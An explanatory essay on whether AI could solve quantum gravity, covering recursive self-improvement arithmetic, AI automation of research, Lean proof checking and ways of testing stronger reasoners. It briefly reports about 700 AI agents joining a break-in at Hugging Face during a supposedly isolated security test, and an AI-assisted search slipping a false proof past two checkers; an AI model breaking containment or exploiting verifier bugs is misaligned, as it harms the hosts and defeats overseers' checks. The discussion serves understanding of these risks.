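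A more systematic comparison supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, took results from physics papers and changed one of the conditions, so that a model had to notice which of the original arguments no longer worked. They gave 43 of these problems to five models, with and without tools for calculation and searching. On the problems that a model answered both with and without tools, the tools reduced calculation errors from 123 to 67, while the number of conceptual errors stayed about the same. But none of the five models was as capable as Astra, and the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 of the 43 problems completely when it had tools.

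Taste may develop more slowly than skill at calculation because it is harder to train. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with known answers and reward it for each correct answer. Physicists may take years to find out whether a research question was a good one, and they often disagree even then. Models could still learn taste, since human physicists learn it from the same slow feedback, largely by watching what became of other people's ideas. The literature that models have read contains a record of what became of those ideas.

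Several physicists think the gap will close soon. Early in 2026 Schwartz wrote in *vibe physics*, on Anthropic's website, that AI was not yet doing science from start to finish, but that with suitable prompts he could get Claude to do frontier research, which had not been possible three months before. In January 2026 Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that there was about a 50 percent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years. He expected it to write, largely by itself, papers as good as those of leading theorists such as Witten. Even Oppenheim thinks it is probably only a matter of time before AI reaches quantum gravity.

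Kaplan's company sells the models he was talking about, but his forecast is specific enough to test, and by early 2029 it will be clear whether he was right. The recent trend supports him. In December 2025 Kajuri compared AI to a beginning graduate student who needs close supervision, and less than a year later the best agents could do calculations across more specialties than any single physicist. But calculation was the easiest part of physics to train models to do, so this progress is only indirect evidence of how quickly they will learn to choose their own questions.

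Altman has suggested solving quantum gravity as the test for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he asked Deutsch in September 2025 whether a future model, "GPT-8", would qualify if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so. Deutsch said he thought it would. The explanation matters because a model that had carried out someone else's plan would have little to explain. Chandrasekaran's theory would not meet this condition even if every equation were correct, because he chose the question and the physical assumptions himself.

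### Could a machine have found general relativity?

A test with a known answer would be easier to judge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people had written by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Such a model could not have memorized the theory. Judges could check its answer against known results, including the extra 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit shifts, without waiting for new experiments.

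The choice of cutoff year matters a great deal. Einstein had his central idea, that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, in 1907, and in 1911 he published a paper that used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. The geometry he needed had been in print since about 1900. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore have read both the idea and the mathematics. It would still have to combine them, which took Einstein four more years and several wrong turns. A model with a 1906 cutoff would also have to discover the idea Einstein started from, which would be a much better test of taste.

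The main practical difficulty is that people had not written very much by then. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a set of models called Ranke-4B on text up to various dates, the earliest of them 1913. Each model has four billion parameters and learned from about 80 billion tokens. Alibaba trained a modern model of the same size on 36 trillion tokens, about 450 times as many. If a model with so little training fails to find general relativity, this may only show that it never learned to reason well.

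Later knowledge can also leak into the training text, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a model whose training text was supposed to include nothing written after 1930. They found that an early version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. A similar leak about physics could easily ruin the test, because a single sentence about curved spacetime would give away the central idea.

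Michael Hla made a direct attempt in 2026 with a small model he had trained on text from before 1900. When he described the results of later experiments to it, it sometimes suggested that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, but it came nowhere near Einstein's equations. Hla knew which experiments to describe and which answers to look for, and he thought the model was too small to reason properly.

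A larger model might do better, and a clean success would be the best evidence so far that AI can find a new physical theory. It would count strongly against the view that models only recombine their training data. But it could not support the strict reading, because a human found general relativity.

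## Would a capable enough system have to be designed by earlier AI systems?

The best AI agents of 2026 could do almost any well-posed calculation but seldom found a good question by themselves. If quantum gravity needs a much better mind than that, somebody has to make it, and some people think only other machines could. The argument goes as follows:

1. Solving quantum gravity, or explaining dark energy, takes a mind well beyond a human one.
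2. Humans cannot design such a mind directly.
3. They can build a machine slightly better than themselves at designing minds, and that machine can design one slightly better again.
4. Enough repetitions lead to a mind that can solve the problem.

This repeated redesign, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell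 people how to control it.

Good expected people to build the first such machine themselves, and he spent much of his paper on how they might do it. He therefore offers no support for the claim that humans cannot design one.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered what would follow if people built a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. Whether that machine would lead to much more intelligent ones depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than people, by some measure, and each later machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before. After 25 generations, the machines are more than ten times as intelligent as people. But if each gain is half the size of the last (10 percent,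 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), the machines never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than people, however many generations follow.

Chalmers thought denying this condition was the most promising way to resist the argument. Two years later, he replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the condition.

The claim that humans can't directly make a mind much better than their own is also doubtful, because makers don't have to understand what they make. The developers of a language model choose its general structure, training text and rewards, and training then adjusts billions of numbers that nobody could have set by hand. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and soon played far better than its designers. Natural selection produced human brains without any understanding.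 So a chain of AI designers is probably not necessary in principle, but people might still need one to build a capable enough system in a reasonable time.

### How long each improvement takes

A simple model shows when a chain of designers would speed up. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let E be all the research that has ever gone into it. The model assumes that

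A = Eʳ

where r is the return to research. If doubling E doubles the quality, r is 1, and if it quadruples the quality, r is 2. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, so that research goes twice as fast whenever the software gets twice as good. Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the research also goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

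2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go like this:

| r | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Experiments take time and computers have physical limits, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

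Whether r is above 1 matters less for physics than it usually does in arguments about an intelligence explosion, where it decides whether progress speeds up or slows down. With r = 1.1, ten doublings take just under 8 years, and with r = 0.9 they take about 14 and a half. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims: that some quantity such as intelligence will grow, that its growth will accelerate, and that this will cause a break in human history. Building a machine that solves quantum gravity requires only the first, provided there is enough growth. Improvements could come ever more slowly and still produce such a machine, though if r were 0.5, human physicists might well solve the problem first.

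A more serious problem is that the model doesn't measure how clever the AI researchers are. Software that is a thousand times more efficient can run a thousand times as many copies of the same AI researcher, but none of the copies is any cleverer. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues more hopefully that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, then a cleverer machine is worth more to research than a count of equivalent researchers suggests.

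### What r might be

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, while at 3.6 it takes about three-fifths as long. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, complained that half the inputs to another of their estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

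Ho and Whitfill tried two ways of measuring r. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but the margins of error were very wide. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, depend on a way of passing signals around parts of a network that draws heavily on computer vision research.

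For their other estimate, Ho and Whitfill used figures for OpenAI from late 2022 onwards. The company's spending on compute, or computing power, grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If compute makes up two-thirds of research effort and staff the other third, then

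r ≈ 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is very close to 1, but it describes a company that adds people and computers at the same time. AI systems that improve their own software add researchers without adding computers for experiments. In one standard economic model, that cuts the return to a third, which lowers the estimate to about 0.32 and makes each doubling take more than four times as long as the last. The same correction puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. If research cannot keep growing without more compute, there is no explosion whatever the value of r.

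None of these numbers is reliable enough to settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill say that economists designed the model for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and that it has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. They would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing what they discover.

A high return to efficiency might not be enough for an intelligence explosion. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI systems also have to take over tasks that only humans could do before, and the slower of the two processes determines whether an explosion happens. For example, if people must still do a tenth of a project at their old pace, the project can't go more than ten times faster, even if machines finish the rest instantly.

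### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how useful a better model would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or computers. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Raising the score by one point takes roughly 15 percent better algorithms. In recent years, algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown, so 15 percent better algorithms take about 15 percent more research. Each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to sustain the acceleration.

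The actual figure seems to be lower than 15 percent a point. In the spring of 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025 the benefit had not been clearly above zero, and the company's models had since gained 16 points on the index. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. At 15 percent, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect is growing, so the latest points may have added considerably more than the first.

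Most of the other evidence also comes from the companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. In the same month, OpenAI announced what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's account, people still set the research priorities and had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

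Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with the 26 percent figure, because even if a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster.

Good's machine would have to do whole research projects, including choosing what to try. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two finished but not yet public AI papers. One paper was about the personalities language models can take on, and the other was about how a model could detect data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as if it were a submission to NeurIPS,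 a leading AI conference.

The agents managed all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault they met, although most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But the researchers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Both agents had started with sensible ideas, much like the researchers' own, but gave up the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults the researchers later found, but the agents added caveats when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed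 in much the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The strongest models of late 2026 might also have done better. Still, the agents had trouble with open-ended research, the part that a chain of AI designers could not leave to people. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the progress in AI depends on it. If most progress comes from making many small changes and keeping those that raise a score, agents may already be able to do much of the work.

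### Nobody can score a theory halfway

Nobody can measure whether an idea about spacetime has brought physicists 10 percent closer to the right theory of quantum gravity, whereas developers can time their code or count a chess program's wins. A series of AI systems could therefore become extremely good at designing AI systems, a skill developers can test, without getting better at thinking of physical theories.

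Cunningham and colleagues allow for something like this in their model. They separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful elsewhere, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. They also show how an acceleration can run out when AI speeds up only one of two necessary parts of a process. The same arithmetic applies to a physicist who spends 50 days deciding what to calculate and 50 days calculating. If AI makes the calculations a thousand times faster, the project still takes 50.05 days, about half as long as before.

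A developer could try to score parts of the problem, such as whether a theory reduces to general relativity. But specialists could not agree on whether Chandrasekaran's theory does, so a program is unlikely to score such work reliably. Checking a theory's prediction against the measured value of Λ would be easier, but the size of the error wouldn't be a measure of partial progress. A theory with the right central idea and one calculation mistake might miss by fifty powers of ten, and a worthless theory might miss by less.

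An AI reviewer could perhaps provide the score. If AI can already recognize good research better than it can produce it, developers could reward a model for satisfying the reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that it can, because the agents' own automated reviewer never accepted a draft and the human authors rejected the two final papers too. Both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one. An AI reviewer can also miss a paper's main flaw, as a second model did when it criticized Hsu's paper on quantum mechanics before publication.

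A more promising hope is that skill carries over from scored tasks to unscored ones. Human physicists seem to learn this way. They spend years on textbook problems with known answers, and some go on to have good ideas about unsolved problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a machine trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use, either of which would help with almost everything.

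There is also a little evidence that AI judgment is improving. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Its 2025 models did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, did better 64 percent of the time. This is again a company's own figure. An experiment in AI research can also often show within days whether a choice was good, while in quantum gravity that can take decades. Nobody has tested whether judgment about AI research carries over to physics, though a model trained only on old texts, such as the one Hassabis proposed, would give researchers a way to try.

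The objection is weaker for dark energy, where much of the work can be scored. Cosmologists can check how well a new method recovers the right answer from simulated galaxies, and engineers can simulate a telescope before they build it. The only part as hard to score as quantum gravity is explaining why Λ is so small.

### Other ways to get a better mind

People could also keep making AI systems larger without handing the design over to AI. Epoch AI's data imply that a tenfold increase in training compute has accompanied a gain of about 15 points on its index, almost as much as Anthropic's models gained between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues collected, so a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. But each further gain of that size takes about ten times as much compute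 as the last, and electricity or money will eventually run short. The index is also built from tests with known answers, so a higher score doesn't guarantee better ideas about spacetime.

Another possibility is to use many agents at once. If each of a thousand agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the right idea, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 63 percent of the time. But copies of one model are far from independent, and if they all share the same blind spot, a million of them will do no better than one. Someone would also have to recognize the right idea among the wrong ones, which raises the scoring problem again. Large groups of agents are much better suited to long calculations that they can divide up, like the three-loop calculation that several copies of Claude shared.

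Rees was also thinking of genetically altered humans. They would start with human curiosity and could explain themselves to other people, but developing them would take a very long time. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic predictors then available would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points. Much larger changes may become possible, but each generation would still need about 25 years to grow up and learn physics, so ten rounds of improvement would take about 250 years. AI systems that design their successors might complete ten rounds within a few years.

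In 2026, laboratories were using larger models, more agents and AI designers at the same time. If a machine ever solves quantum gravity, earlier AI systems will very probably have helped to design it. Their help might not have been necessary, but it would have made the work quicker.

### Should anyone slow the process down?

Some of the people who run these laboratories want it to go more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. He asked for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Altman agreed that the pace needed to be controlled, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

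The main worry is that capabilities could improve faster than people can make them safe. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden gains would leave less time to add safeguards, and that laws and institutions might not keep up. A company or country could also turn a small lead into a very large one. If AI systems design their successors, a flaw in one system could pass to later ones, especially if people have to trust each system's judgment of the next.

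The danger has already appeared in practice. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what OpenAI had meant to be an isolated security test. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

In 1965, Good opened a paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind and suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

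Physicists would lose little by waiting, compared with what might go wrong. In the doubling model, a two-year pause delays every later improvement by only two years, and physicists could keep using the systems they already have. Telescopes would keep collecting data on dark energy, so a pause of a year or two might not delay finding out whether it changes. A theory of quantum gravity could well come later, and some physicists would not live to see it, but nobody's safety depends on having it soon.

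## How could people know that a machine's answer was right?

If a machine produced a theory of quantum gravity, physicists would have to find out whether its mathematics was correct and whether it described the universe. By late November 2026, mathematicians could check machine-written proofs that were too long for anyone to read, but testing a theory against nature still required measurements.

### Proofs too long to read

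Mathematicians first had this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove the four-colour theorem. They proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour.

Appel and Haken started by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the one with the fewest regions. That map cannot contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, one could merge that region into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the region in a colour that none of its three neighbours had. Appel and Haken drew up, largely by hand, a list of nearly 1,500 more complicated arrangements, at least one of which the map must contain. They then used a computer to show that the map cannot contain any of these arrangements either, so no map needs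 five colours.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense, because nobody could go through the computer's part and see that it was right. He compared relying on the computer to the practice of imaginary Martian mathematicians, who so admired a genius called Simon that they accepted "Simon says" whenever his arguments were too long to write down. Tymoczko believed the theorem, but he thought mathematicians now knew it the way physicists know things, from an experiment that could have gone wrong.

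Long human proofs are also hard to check. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry, originally took up some 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers, and probably nobody has read them all. The mistakes that readers found in the four-colour proof in the 1980s were in the part people had checked by hand.

The Kepler conjecture was an even harder case for referees. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, the twelve referees worked on it for four years and would say only that they were 99 percent sure. Hales decided to have a computer check every logical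 step. He announced the project in 2003 and completed it in August 2014. Meanwhile, Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem.

### How a small program checks a huge proof

In formal verification, a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The steps in a formal proof are so small that each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One such rule is that B follows from A and "A implies B". A program can apply this rule by comparing strings of symbols, without using any information about the proof's overall strategy.

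The best-known system of this kind is Lean. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013, when companies used such tools to show that critical software had no bugs. Lean has a large part that translates what a person or an AI writes into elementary steps, and a small part, the kernel, that only checks those steps. A mistake in the large part should do no harm, because the kernel will reject bad steps wherever they came from. Mathematicians share their formal definitions and theorems in a library called Mathlib.

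An unreliable language model can produce a reliable proof if the proof is checked by a kernel, the core of a proof-checking program. The model works statistically and sometimes makes things up, while the kernel applies fixed rules, so the check doesn't depend on the model's ability or honesty. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes this point in response to the worry that one computer is just checking another's work.

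AI has also made formal proofs much faster to write. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with de Moura, reports that Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when someone asked whether AI would help. A few months later, Claude did the work in 11 days.

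### The AI proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that one of its internal systems had solved a problem about the equations of fluid flow. The problem was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and the system's proof shows that it can. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

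Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the AI's proof was correct. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had run it through checkers they had built themselves. But the same article reports a debate about whether the proof answers the original question, which no proof checker can decide.

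The most thoroughly checked result is the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and its extension to values of s for which this sum is infinite. The values that make the function zero determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of them, apart from a simple known family, have a real part of exactly ½. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 20 November he released a proof that consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line for eight hours every day would need 16 years to read it.

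One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo also checked it and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

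People scrutinized the following week's claims much less. Two of them concern a quantity called the permanent. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians know a quick way to find the determinant of a large table, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of his conjecture, both with Lean versions. Three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

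Root.cz also reports that OpenAI published nine more papers the next day. One claims that the best possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n tables takes about n^2.25 steps. If so, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method students learn. This proof also has a Lean version, but in its first days there was no record of anyone checking all of it.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

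A valid proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) lists four questions people should ask about such a proof: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean.

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem. The obvious way to write it in Lean is to state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This compiles, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice at once. This mistake makes the statement impossible to prove, but one that made it trivial to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept the proof.

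The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it more than a year before Alpöge's proof. The statement fits on one line, experts had examined it, and two separate tools confirmed that it was what he had proved.

Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the proof's success is the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, because a slightly wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false.

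Sometimes the formal proof leaves out the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimated that, of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture of Christer Lech that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, though a reader who saw the word "Lean" might easily assume that it did. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

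In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a hurried attempt to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. For example, if a shared library contained a wrong definition, later proofs would build on it.

Physicists have no agreed one-line statement of what a theory of quantum gravity must do. Before a formal check, they would have to define the theory's quantum states and say precisely what it means for the theory to reduce to general relativity. Most of the disagreement might be about those definitions. Once physicists had settled them, a formal check could resolve some disputes quickly. For example, Oppenheim says that part of Chandrasekaran's argument is circular, and the proof checker Lean does not accept circular proofs. Lean would also expose a gap where a step is only plausible.

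### Can a proof fool the checker?

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he then published. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually leads to 1 from every starting number. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

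de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. The proof used this gap to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel within an hour of the bug report, and nanoda's had been ready for a week.

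De Moura is somewhat reassured that the false proof needed two different bugs. That is fair, but it also shows that an AI-assisted search can get a false proof past two checkers at once. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

Lean's developers responded with better checkers. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent if standard set theory is. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. So Claude wrote one of the programs that later approved its own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This would be alarming if it were the only check, but Lean's official kernel and several programs by outside developers accepted the proof too. These programs worked from an inert copy,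 so harmful code hidden among the 17 million lines could not interfere.

### Questioning a stronger reasoner

People can sometimes test a stronger reasoner without a written proof. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave an example that uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the dots of one produces the other. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to relabel 50 dots, so nobody could try them all.

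Suppose a machine claims that graphs A and B are different, and a person who cannot tell wants to test it. The person goes through these steps:

1. Secretly toss a coin to choose A or B.
2. Relabel the dots of the chosen graph at random.
3. Show the result to the machine and ask which graph it came from.

If the graphs really differ, a powerful enough machine can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the relabelled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so no amount of intelligence can do better than guessing. A false claim survives one round with a chance of ½, and 20 rounds with a chance of

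(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. The person only has to shuffle labels and keep the coin toss secret.

A similar method can check an enormous sum. Take the formula g(x, y) = x + 2xy and add up its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the total is 4. Suppose a machine claims that the total is 6. The checker asks for the sum with x left open, which should be

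g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 4x

To support its false total, the machine has to give a different formula whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 6, such as 6x. The checker picks a random number for x, say 10. The machine's formula gives 60, but g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 10 + 30 = 40, so the claim fails. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula would pass only if the checker happened to pick the one value where the lines agree.

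With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms. The checker needs only 100 rounds, each of which fixes one variable at a random value, and then a single calculation of the original formula. If the checker picks from a trillion values each time and each round's formula is linear, the chance of accepting a false total is at most one in ten billion.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that IP = PSPACE, which shows how far such questioning can go. IP is the class of problems whose answers a checker can confirm by asking random questions, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. PSPACE includes every problem in NP, the class whose answers come with short written proofs, and most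 computer scientists believe that it includes many more. If they are right, a checker with limited computing power can confirm answers to many more problems by asking questions than by reading short proofs.

A machine could use this kind of exchange to show physicists that it had done a huge calculation correctly, but not that the calculation was about our universe. In the graph test, the checker has complete copies of both graphs and knows which one it chose. Nobody has a complete copy of the laws of nature to compare with a theory. Lean has the same limit, because it can only check what follows from the definitions someone gives it.

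### Does the theory describe nature?

People usually check a theory by testing a prediction that would be surprising if the theory were wrong. In 1818 Siméon Poisson tried to refute Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light by showing that it predicted a bright spot in the centre of a round disc's shadow, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much such a success counts. The odds in favour of a theory are multiplied by the chance of the result if the theory is true, divided by its chance if the theory is false. Suppose physicists give a machine's theory odds of 1 to 1,000. It then makes three correct predictions, each of which had a chance of only 1 in 20 if the theory was false. The odds become

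(1/1,000) × 20 × 20 × 20 = 8

or 8 to 1 in its favour. This assumes that the three results are independent and that nobody adjusted the theory to fit them. Physicists would not need to understand the theory to run the test. They could keep a new measurement secret, much like the coin toss in the graph test, and ask the machine what they had found.

Successful predictions still do not prove a theory true everywhere. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to argue that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where he said it would be. He later proposed another unseen planet, near the Sun, to explain Mercury's odd motion, but that planet does not exist. The real cause was that Newton's theory is slightly inaccurate so close to the Sun. A theory of quantum gravity that passed every test with heavy, slow objects could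 also fail near the Planck energy.

A theory that makes no testable prediction, such as Chandrasekaran's, is hard to check. Xataka points out that Lean could check the mathematics announced around the same time, but physicists had no similar tool for checking his paper.

Some philosophers think there can be other evidence. Richard Dawid argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists have some reason to trust an untested theory if they have searched hard for alternatives and found none, if earlier theories that also had no known alternatives turned out to be right, and if the theory explains things it was not designed to explain. In 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk replied in *Nature* that such reasoning threatened the integrity of physics. They are right that physicists may fail to find alternatives only because they lack imagination.

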